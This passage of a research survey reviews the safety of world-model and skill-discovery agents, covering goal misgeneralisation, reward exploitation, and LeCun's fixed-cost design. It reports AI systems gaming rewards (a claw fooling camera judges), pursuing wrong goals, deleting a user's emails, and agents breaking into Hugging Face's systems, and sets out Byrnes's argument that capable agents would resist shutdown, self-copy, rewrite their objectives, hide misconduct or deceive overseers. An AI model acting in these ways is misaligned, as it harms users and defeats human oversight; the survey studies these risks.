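Several details limit what HaSD would do for a physical robot. The formula that stood in for the human always used the hazards' true locations. Hussonnois and colleagues also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour, using drawings of the agent's path, and got similar though noisier results. But a drawn path is much easier to judge than a video of a robot arm at work. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD followed the preferences no better than LSD. Because early behaviour is too uniform to compare, the agent first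 trained on variety alone, without feedback, for 30,000 steps in the round room. A real robot would have no safety signal during this period.

If α is negative, the agent earns more reward for whatever people rejected, and the researchers found that this can lead it to discover skills contrary to human values. They recommend keeping α positive. A sign error could make it negative, and so could someone with access to the preference data who wanted harmful skills.

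### A robot that learned outside simulation

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, moved skill discovery onto a physical robot, the four-legged Unitree A1. Their method, URSA, collected five hours of experience and trained its policy mostly on short rollouts in a world model. An encoder compressed the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers, whose typical values defined a skill, such as a low crawl or a brisk walk. URSA stored 4,096 skills and replaced near-duplicates to keep the collection varied.

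Because a fall could damage the robot, Grillotti and colleagues defined a set of safe states by hand. A state is safe if the robot's uprightness score u is above 0.7, and URSA stores no skill from an unsafe state. Each step has a cost of 0.7 − u, and training tries to keep the expected sum of future costs at or below zero for every skill.

As written, this rule limits only the average, so it allows some falls. If u runs from 0 to 1, a fully upright robot contributes −0.3 per step and a robot lying flat contributes 0.7. A robot that stands 80% of the time and lies flat the rest of the time averages −0.1, which satisfies the rule. In a second experiment, where the robot learned to walk and turn at chosen speeds, the researchers counted only shortfalls below 0.7, so good posture at one moment couldn't offset a fall at another.

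The variety of skills URSA had learned was useful when the robot was damaged. In tests where joints or whole legs were disabled, URSA tried up to eight of its stored skills to find one that still worked. It outperformed every method it was compared with in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones, though the real results come from only two runs.

URSA was also less unsupervised than its name (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition) suggests. In the main experiment, a hand-written reward encouraged forward speed. People chose which measurements the encoder received, and Grillotti and colleagues note that leaving out the rear legs would probably have made rear-leg movement less varied. People also carried the robot back whenever it left the training area. Uprightness does not depend on where the robot is, so a robot trotting upright towards a staircase would have counted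 as safe.

### The return of supervision

Skill discovery was meant to save people the work of specifying behaviour, but each fix brings some of that work back. Yang's method, FoG, uses a large pretrained model to score states against a person's stated intentions, then reweights the reward with those scores. A cheetah trained with FoG stopped rolling and avoided hazardous areas, but only after someone had specified what to avoid. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) builds its space of skills from example movements before exploration starts. *COLLIE* (2026) uses a small number of human labels, and the method in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois et al., 2026) requests human input only when needed.

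*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) instead makes each skill control a single variable, such as the position of one object. The skills then avoid some side effects even if avoiding them isn't part of the later goal. This suits a simulator that lists its variables, but a robot working from camera images would first need a model that separates the mug from the box.

An hour of comparing drawings is far less work than designing a complete reward or demonstrating every movement. Anticipating every dangerous behaviour is harder. Suppose an engineer forbids the robot arm to move fast near people or to press hard on anything. The arm may still learn to slide a full mug slowly and gently against a power strip, because nobody thought to forbid it. Human feedback can catch this, but only after the arm has done it in front of someone who notices. Practising in simulation first would help only if the simulator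 modelled spilled water and electricity.

There seem to be no tests large enough to settle how much supervision an agent needs. Skill discovery itself still works poorly on complicated bodies. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports that METRA, a leading distance-maximising method, produced no meaningful behaviour on a body with many joints. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) continued the work on legged robots, but no larger trial of the safety methods, on more complex robots or outside a laboratory, appears to have been published that year.

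### Does very capable AI need open-ended learning?

Some researchers regard exploration without a fixed task as necessary for AI that exceeds people at most things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system as one whose products remain both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, a later product T′ exists with

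E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that something harder to predict is always still to come. It is learnable if studying more products always helps, meaning that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. This excludes the noisy television, because once the observer knows that the screen shows static there is nothing further to learn.

By this definition, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended within its game, since it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could then study. AdA, an agent trained on billions of variants of simulated tasks, stopped producing much that was new after about a month. A model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended, because it can't surprise an observer who has learned the dataset. Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI would have to keep making discoveries, as scientists do, and that no dataset collected in advance is likely to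 teach this efficiently. They propose combining open-ended search with large pretrained models, which already reflect what people find interesting. They concede that a sufficient dataset is possible in principle, so their argument is only about the fastest path.

They also warn that an open-ended system often has no clear objective for a person to correct and is unpredictable by design. Their definition requires that what the system produces be learnable, so a system whose products become too complex for people to follow is no longer open-ended for people. They want safety research to proceed alongside the development of these systems, because the solutions may depend on the design.

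Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that safety work has to come before wide use. They write mainly about agents built on language models, but their central point applies to any system that keeps seeking novelty. If an observer's predictions must get worse for the system's later products, then the products used to judge its safety today will become less and less representative. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a triangle in which improving two always worsens the third.

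The point about outdated judgements is stronger than the triangle. The definition implies that some later products will be harder to foresee, although a surprising product can be harmless, as AlphaGo's moves were. The triangle is an assertion. Its supporting example is a fast-growing library of add-ons for the software agent OpenClaw, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities, but any software written in a hurry could have similar problems. In another of the paper's examples, an agent deleted a user's emails because it had lost an instruction to ask first from its memory, which had nothing to do with a search for novelty.

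The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues don't want broad restrictions on open-ended research, and they accept that such methods can help safety by generating unusual tests. They suggest keeping exploration near behaviour already known to be safe, limiting how much each new product may differ from the last, and testing continuously. They favour tighter limits for robots than for art or games. With URSA, a developer could freeze the collection of stored skills and test every one before the robot goes near people. That isn't possible for a robot that keeps learning after release, because its collection is never finished.

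## Will the agent pursue the goal it was trained on in a new situation?

After an agent has learned from video or exploration, developers give it a task, usually by training it further with a reward. This training covers only some of the situations the agent will meet in use. If a simpler goal coincides with the intended one in all the situations it covers, training does not favour the intended one. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent then competently pursues the simpler goal in a situation where the two differ.

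In the experiments on this problem, designers wrote the rewards, and most agents learned without a pretrained self-supervised model. The results still matter for models trained without labels, because the problem arises when the reward is introduced. A world model learns what actions do but not which results people want. The reward has to specify that, and it leaves the same ambiguities whatever the model learned beforehand.

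### Three ways to fail

Suppose engineers reward the robot arm for putting a mug on a shelf, and the shelf stands at the left end of the table in every training attempt. They then move the shelf to the right end. If the arm drops the mug or gets stuck, it is incompetent, but if it carries the mug smoothly to the left end and lets go where the shelf used to be, its goal has misgeneralised.

A badly written reward causes a different failure, in which the agent scores highly by exploiting the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people judged from video whether a simulated claw had grasped a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. When an agent's goal misgeneralises, the reward is correct but the agent scores poorly on it.

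Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the difference between incompetence and a wrong goal into a formal test. Let τ be the path an agent takes in a new environment. They compute

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where R runs over possible goals, d runs over fixed rules of behaviour with no goal behind them, and η is the probability given to each beforehand. If the reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, the agent is pursuing some goal, only not the intended one. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 0.07. The sums quickly become too large to compute in bigger environments, so most other evidence comes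 from watching what agents do.

Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach states as bad as that goal allows.

### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but the rest of the level varied, so the agent could not memorise a route. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places.

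The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It collected the coin only slightly more often than an agent that could not see the coin would have by accident. In every training level, running right had earned as much reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

The researchers also made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these barely changed when a coin was visible. The critic had learned to favour the wall, while the policy trained on its estimates had learned to move right. Since the two can learn different goals, a policy could depart from the intended goal even if the critic has learned it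 correctly.

Other tests produced the same kind of failure with different cues. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, rewarded for reaching a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third, rewarded for opening chests with keys, collected far more keys than it needed when there were more keys than chests.

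*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it could easily do by following its partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle while its reward kept falling.

More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent was harder to correct, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an algorithm called ACE, which lets the agent keep learning in the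 changed levels without reward information. A robot would need a safe opportunity for this extra learning before a mistake mattered.

### When the telling cases are rare

Suppose collecting the coin earns 1 point, and the coin is at the end of the level in 999 of every 1,000 training levels. An agent that always runs to the end earns 1 point in each of those 999 levels and at worst 0 in the other, so it averages at least 0.999 points per level. Ignoring the coin lowers its expected reward by at most 0.1%.

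Training gives the agent little signal that ignoring the coin is a mistake. Agents also fail by falling into lava, and if an agent finishes about 95% of its levels, chance alone shifts its average over 10,000 levels by about 0.2 percentage points, twice the loss from ignoring the coin. But once the agent is in use and the coin can be anywhere, ignoring it loses most of the reward.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a general version of this. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the simpler one require different behaviour, and β the share of such levels in deployment. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and pursuing the simpler goal in such a level can lose more than C of the true reward. Since training is imperfect, suppose it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε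 of the best. If α is no larger than ε, one of these policies pursues the simpler goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the true reward. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the loss is at most 0.001 in training but exceeds 0.72 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that training could return such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily. If α is zero, even perfect training can't rule out such a policy. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers this case. If the same behaviour is best for two goals in every training situation, training may return a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

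### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels by regret, the gap between the best reward possible in a level and what the agent gets. For a policy π in level θ,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward. An automatic adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. This is called minimax expected regret, because the agent minimises the largest regret that the adversary can find.

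In the coin example, an agent that runs to the end has zero regret in 999 levels and a regret of up to 1 in the remaining level. The adversary would keep choosing that kind of level, so the agent's average regret from ignoring the coin would be up to 1 instead of at most 0.001.

They prove that a policy trained successfully in this way cannot misgeneralise by much. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and so has no regret. A policy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels the adversary can choose. The levels met in use are one such mixture, so the regret there is also at most ε, however much the mixture has changed since training. If the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, the bound rises by the regret that no policy could avoid.

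The proof holds even if nobody knows the wrong goal in advance, but it requires a training environment that can produce the levels in which the goals differ and a reward that is reliable in those levels. For the robot arm, engineers would need a simulator that can move the shelf and a reward that correctly recognises the mug on it in every unusual arrangement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that learned world models could supply such a range of situations. But an adversary that searches a learned model for situations with high regret may also find places where the model is wrong, as a planner does.

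The researchers tested this idea in three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in one corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a maze with keys and chests. Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the levels could reveal which goal the agent had learned, and the researchers varied this share. They compared training on randomly drawn levels with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay stores high-regret levels and trains on them, and ACCEL also edits the stored levels to make new ones.

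With ordinary training, the agents in the corner maze and the key maze misgeneralised until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the cheese-on-a-dish maze, 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact highest possible reward for each level, computed by a separate algorithm, it was robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

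The highest possible reward in a level won't normally be known. The practical substitute was the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in that level, and with it ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key maze. The agent seldom achieved a high reward by luck in levels with many keys and few chests, so its estimated regret was small and the adversary passed over these levels, which would have exposed the wrong goal. The regret-based methods also failed when such levels were too rare for the adversary to find. ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when the original training levels included none of them, but only if its edits could create them.

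### Predicting goals from the training record

A developer might instead accept that agents generalise in odd ways and try to predict how. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to forecast an agent's choices in unfamiliar environments using only the list of goals it had trained on.

The agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares, which they saw as images. Each agent trained for 3 million steps to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then trained for another 3 million steps with a different object. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that earned no points, for a total of 298.

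The researchers then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had not appeared in training. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Nothing in training had rewarded one choice over another.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. The scores could not have predicted choices this well if the agents had no stable preferences.

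Three regularities stood out:

- Some features mattered more than others. Shape usually guided the agents more than colour, and a cross mattered most. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.
- Early goals persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still tended to go for blue objects and diamonds.
- Features that came up twice crowded out new ones. After training on one red object and then a red cross, an agent was more strongly drawn to red, and much less to crosses than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the result.

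To turn these patterns into predictions, the researchers simulated training in miniature. They describe an object by a list of zeros and ones, x, that marks its colour and shape. A table M, the same for all agents, records how much training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal g, the method gives any object x the value

v(x) = (1/k) · (x · Mg) / (g · Mg),

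where k is a constant that limits how strongly agents pursue their goals. The probability of going for an object is proportional to e^v, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1.

With the fitted numbers, an agent trained on a red cross gives a value of about 1.43 to a red cross, 0.90 to a blue cross and 0.35 to a red ring. If it meets a blue cross and a red ring together, the predicted chances are 50% that it chooses the blue cross, 29% that it chooses the red ring and 21% that it chooses neither. A second stage of training starts from these values and changes them only until the new goal's value reaches 1.43. An agent that already values red starts partway to 1.43 when it trains on another red object, so the new shape gains less value, which explains the crowding out.

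The method has 57 adjustable numbers, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where zero would be a perfect match:

| Method of prediction | Mismatch | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
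| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | no prediction |

The 57 numbers were fitted to the same agents, which makes the 87.7% slightly too high, but the mismatch hardly rose, to 0.153, for agents held out of the fitting. Accuracy falls to 79.0% when attempts that reached neither object are excluded and only the two objects are compared. Numbers fitted on agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two, with a mismatch of 0.185. The order of training affected the results in particular cases but added little overall. Earlier stages clearly mattered, and a developer who knew only an agent's latest goal would predict its behaviour noticeably worse.

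It's too early to use such forecasts for a real robot. Brown and Young used one small network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit a hot mug near a child. Some of the regularities may not carry over to other mazes. Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighs colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour when it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Brown and Young also inferred goals only from behaviour, without looking for them inside the network.

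### Would a better starting model help?

The networks in Brown and Young's study began with random weights. A robot built on a self-supervised encoder would begin with features learned from millions of videos, which might make the right goal easier to learn. If the encoder already distinguishes the coin from the wall, the agent needs fewer training examples in which reaching the coin and reaching the wall earn different rewards to learn to pursue the coin.

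Several studies show that pretrained encoders help agents cope with changes in appearance. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* trained 240 encoders and over 10,000 policies for a simulated robot, and found many of the policies surprisingly robust to realistic changes. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan et al., 2022) used a pretrained image encoder to improve generalisation by 55% on average when videos played behind the robot.

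It is less clear whether pre-trained visual representations help agents that learn a world model. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) found little benefit. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) re-examined changes to the visual scene and reached a more favourable conclusion.

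These studies test whether an agent still performs its task when the scene looks different. They don't separate two goals that coincided in training to see which one the agent follows, so they provide little evidence about goal misgeneralisation. A better encoder could even make the problem worse. JEPA training tends to favour steady backgrounds over small moving things, and if the latent state represents the end wall well and the coin poorly, "go to the wall" would be easier to learn than "get the coin". Nobody seems to have measured this.

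### Agents with learned world models

Ngo and colleagues argue that better prediction can make the problem worse. They consider an agent like PlaNet, which plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Suppose the reward model has learned to give high scores to a mug at the left end of the table. With a poor transition model, the arm often drops the mug on the way, but with a better one it reliably delivers the mug to the left end, where there is no shelf. Making the agent more competent in new situations doesn't correct its goal.

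No experiment appears to have shown an agent with a learned world model competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new environment, so the concern rests on argument. Tests of such agents in new environments have mostly found that they perform poorly. In *CausalDreamer* (2026), agents that planned with either of two world models did no better than random on four tasks in environments not seen in training. *Tape* (2026) changed the rules of a simulated world, and a Dreamer-type agent succeeded in about 3.6% of attempts, against 18.7% for a planner given the true rules. These failures are not evidence that the agents' goals are sound, because agents this weak can't show which goals they would pursue if they were capable.

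Checks inside the planner may catch some wrong goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that propose their own intermediate targets, argues that adding a component to reject targets the agent can't reach reduces both incompetence and goal misgeneralisation. But the arm can reach the left end of the table, so a check that only rejects unreachable targets would still let it put the mug there.

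## Would an objective fixed by the designer keep such a system safe?

Goal misgeneralisation arises because a network has to learn its goal through training and can learn a different one from the one intended. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent whose designer writes in its basic goals, so training can't change them. The agent plans with a learned world model and takes the actions with the lowest predicted cost, which includes penalties for dangerous situations.

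### How the agent chooses an action

The agent plans with rollouts, starting from the current latent state s[0]. A component called the actor proposes the actions. The cost module gives every predicted state a number, C(s), and adds the numbers up:

F = C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]).

The actor changes the actions until F is as low as it can make it. The cost of a single state has two parts,

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

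The designer fixes the intrinsic cost (IC), a weighted sum of terms such as excessive force, dangerous heat and an empty battery. LeCun also suggests terms for curiosity and for discomfort at human pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a term for violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour.

TC is the trainable critic, which estimates the intrinsic cost that will follow later, beyond the end of the rollout. The agent stores past states with their costs, and in the simplest version training minimises

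‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖².

A robot arm's critic might learn that a mug at the edge of the table often comes before a crash. A component called the configurator adjusts the weights of the cost terms to suit the current task.

### What the safety argument assumes

LeCun contrasts this design with language models, which developers make safer by further training. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe by design. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises another talk, in which he compared the remaining risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

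The conclusion that such an agent would be safe depends on four assumptions:

- The designer can write a cost that is high for every harmful outcome.
- The latent state contains the information that this cost needs.
- The world model and the critic predict harm before the agent acts.
- The agent always acts by minimising this cost, and nothing weakens the cost later.

### Writing down what counts as harm

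LeCun argues that specifying an objective is easier than programming behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find another way to reach its objective when conditions change. This flexibility is an advantage when the objective is right, but it also lets an agent find new ways to satisfy an incomplete objective.

An objective is easier to write for some jobs than for others. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs plans applications in industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and health care. Chemical plants already measure pressure and temperature, and engineers know the limits, but nobody has a comparable list of limits for a robot in a kitchen.

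OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He says the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". But if he is right about the agents, they caused harm by pursuing their objective faithfully, and an agent that minimises a fixed cost would do the same wherever the designer left out a rule. LeCun can answer that his guardrails would be part of the objective rather than placed around it, but someone would still have to think of each one.

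Other terms in the objective can outweigh even a rule that the designer has written, because the design adds them all together. Suppose the arm gets a penalty of 1 for every second that the mug isn't on the shelf and 50 for touching a hand. There is a 2% chance that a hand is in the way, and waiting to make sure takes three seconds. Moving now has an expected penalty of 0.02 × 50 = 1, and waiting has a penalty of 3, so the arm moves. If the penalty for touching a hand were 500, the arm would wait. A stricter design would forbid any plan whose predicted chance of contact exceeds a limit, however well the plan does on the other terms. The limit must be above zero, because no prediction is certain and the arm would otherwise never move.

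### A fixed cost over a learned state

The intrinsic cost takes a learned latent state as its input. A rule about hands therefore works only if the encoder represents hands, and training without labels doesn't guarantee that it will.

The numbers in the latent state can also change meaning when the encoder is retrained. Under Klindt and colleagues' theorem, the best guarantee available for a JEPA, the encoder recovers the true quantities only up to a rotation or reflection. Let h be the distance from the gripper to the nearest hand and m the position of the mug. Suppose one training run produces z = (h, m), and the designer adds a fixed penalty whenever the first number is small. After retraining, the encoder might produce z = (m, h), which the theorem also allows. The same penalty would then apply to certain mug positions and ignore the distance to the hand.

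A cost that only measures the distance to a goal photograph still works after the encoder changes, because the engineers can encode the photograph again. But a single photograph can't express a rule like "no hand near the gripper". To keep that rule working, engineers could freeze the encoder, which would stop it from improving, or train a hand detector on labelled images after every change. The detector would be a learned part of the guardrail, with shortcuts of its own.

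A rule based on a physical sensor, such as a force limit on the gripper, avoids the problem at the moment of contact. It can't help the planner avoid contact unless the world model also predicts the force.

LeCun's design lets corrections from the cost pass back into the encoder and the world model, during learning as well as planning. If engineers trained the encoder this way with no other constraint, it could lower the cost by representing a scene with a hand in it as if the hand were absent. The prediction objective pushes against this, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly.

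### Learned judgement and a determined search

The critic is a network trained on examples, like the critic in CoinRun that learned to assign a higher value to the wall than to the coin. It has to predict the cost of whatever happens after the rollout ends. If the robot arm has never spilled water on a power strip, its stored experience contains no cost for doing so, and the critic has no basis for predicting one. LeCun's design also lets the memory store imagined states, so the critic can be trained on the world model's errors.

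The actor then searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and this favours plans whose costs the model or the critic underestimates, a form of model exploitation. Suppose the planner compares 500 plans, 200 of which would hit a hand, and the guardrail overlooks 1% of collisions at random. The chance that it overlooks at least one of the 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If the colliding plans take the direct route and therefore have the lowest cost, then about 87% of the time the planner will choose one that the guardrail missed. A guardrail that looks 99% reliable on randomly chosen plans can thus fail on most of the plans the agent selects. LeCun's version searches more efficiently because all its modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would lower the cost. Attackers use the same calculation to make adversarial examples.

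The paper does contain a partial remedy. LeCun's world model can predict several possible futures, depending on variables z that stand for whatever the agent doesn't know. For opponents in games, he has the agent consider the values of z with the highest cost. A designer could extend this to safety and choose the actions a that solve

minimise over a the maximum over z of F(a, z).

The arm would then plan for the possibility that a hand is behind the box. But this works only if the world model can represent that possibility, and an agent that always plans for the worst case may do very little.

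### Ways around the cost

Planning is slow, and the agent's single world model can serve only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode, in which a policy trained on the agent's plans chooses actions without using the world model or the cost.

A policy trained on plans that always wait for hands will probably wait for hands in similar situations. In unfamiliar ones it can misgeneralise like any other policy, and the guardrail, though intact, is not used to stop it. Checking each action against the cost function before carrying it out would fix this, but would make the system somewhat slower.

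The configurator can also weaken a guardrail, because a term has no effect if the configurator sets its weight to zero. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. He warns that letting the configurator alter it in complex ways could make the agent's basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. He suggests limiting the configurator to simple changes of weight and giving it more freedom over the critic. It would be safer still to prevent it from changing the guardrail weights at all. He leaves open how the configurator should learn to divide a task into subgoals.

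In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that a system unsure of an action's outcome should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as infants do when they throw toys from a highchair to watch them fall. A cost function that rewards such experiments works against the uncertainty penalty that makes methods such as MOPO cautious, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

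### A small test of constraints inside a planner

Nobody appears to have published a test of LeCun's whole design. The planner in the V-JEPA 2 experiments minimised only the distance to a goal, without any safety term. SafeDreamer, an agent built on Dreamer's world model and introduced in 2023, does test one component, a safety limit inside the planner. Its world model learns to predict two quantities, the reward and a safety cost that the simulator charges for such things as entering a hazard. The agent tries to

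maximise expected reward subject to expected cost ≤ b,

where b is the limit. If enough of its planner's rollouts stay within the limit, the planner chooses among those by reward. If not, it looks for the sequences with the lowest cost, so that safety takes priority when the agent is already in trouble. SafeDreamer's developers report nearly zero cost on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments with hazards, including tasks in which the agent sees only camera images.

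That is good evidence that a learned model can support a constraint, and that the constraint needn't stop the agent from doing its task. It doesn't show whether a designer can write the cost function. The simulator has the location of every hazard and reports each violation correctly, but this information isn't available in a real kitchen. The agent also learned to predict the cost by committing violations, which do no harm in simulation. A record without violations doesn't prove that there will be none in the future. An agent that causes an accident in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without one.

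### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents of this general kind, accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to very capable AI. He thinks it might also be controllable, but only if someone solves the hard problem of what the intrinsic cost should contain, which the paper leaves open. LeCun suggests that a robot could find human pain unpleasant. Nobody knows how to write code that identifies another person's pain in a learned list of unnamed numbers, or what an agent with such a cost would do to reduce it.

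He also objects that the critic evaluates new plans before the intrinsic cost can. If a plan turns out badly, the intrinsic cost corrects the critic only after the agent has carried it out. That is soon enough if the agent broke a mug, but too late if it copied itself to another computer or rewrote its own cost function.

Developers now deal with bad behaviour by running an agent, seeing what goes wrong and changing the objective. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and then to fail suddenly, once an agent can foresee that people will switch it off or alter it and can plan to avoid this. Penalties could make matters worse, because an agent that is penalised when someone notices its misconduct can avoid the penalty by hiding what it does.

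LeCun has argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because an agent pursuing any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before reaching it. But his argument assumes an agent that plans far ahead and understands its developers, and today's latent planners are a long way from that, since they rank movements reliably only a few steps ahead. LeCun told the audience at Brown that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI. The two agree that nobody has built the system in dispute, but they disagree about whether its safety problem will resemble those that engineers have solved before.

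At least one published reply addresses the objections in detail, though it makes a case for further work more than it rebuts them. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture that might meet the objections. It also argues that the design is worth studying even if nobody expects it to work, because finding its faults is practice for judging safety proposals written by AI.

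Byrnes proposes a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He observes that reinforcement learning textbooks cover how to maximise a reward in depth but include very little on which reward to choose. He would begin by studying how the human brain's innate drives lead at least some people to care about others. He thinks a workable reward function probably exists, but says that neither he nor anyone else has one.

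### Adjusting the reward as the agent learns

If no one can write the right objective in advance, perhaps people can correct it along the way. David Silver, the founder of Ineffable Intelligence, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make this case in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit might use heart rate, sleep and the number of steps taken. In a simple version of the idea, the reward is

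r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where each g is a measurement and each w a weight. The user says whether the results are satisfactory, and a second learning process adjusts the weights to improve that feedback. A small amount of human judgement can then steer a large amount of learning. If the agent pushes the user to walk until she is exhausted, her complaint lowers the weight on steps. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games them, and they concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

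Byrnes replies that changing the weights won't help if a very capable agent would do something terrible to maximise any mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps. He has similar doubts about the feedback, because an agent could try to obtain it by pressure or deception.

The proposal is persuasive when mistakes are small, visible and reversible, as with a fitness assistant that annoys its user or a robot arm that moves soft objects slowly under supervision. It is much less persuasive for an agent whose first serious mistake can't be undone. The essay argues that people can correct a bad reward step by step, before the damage becomes large, but that works only if they notice in time and the agent lets them make the correction.

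### Are language models any better specified?

Developers of language models write down how they want a model to behave, but its behaviour comes from training, so nobody can learn its goals by reading the document. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun complains that further training can cover only common questions, leaving endless others that a model may answer with nonsense.

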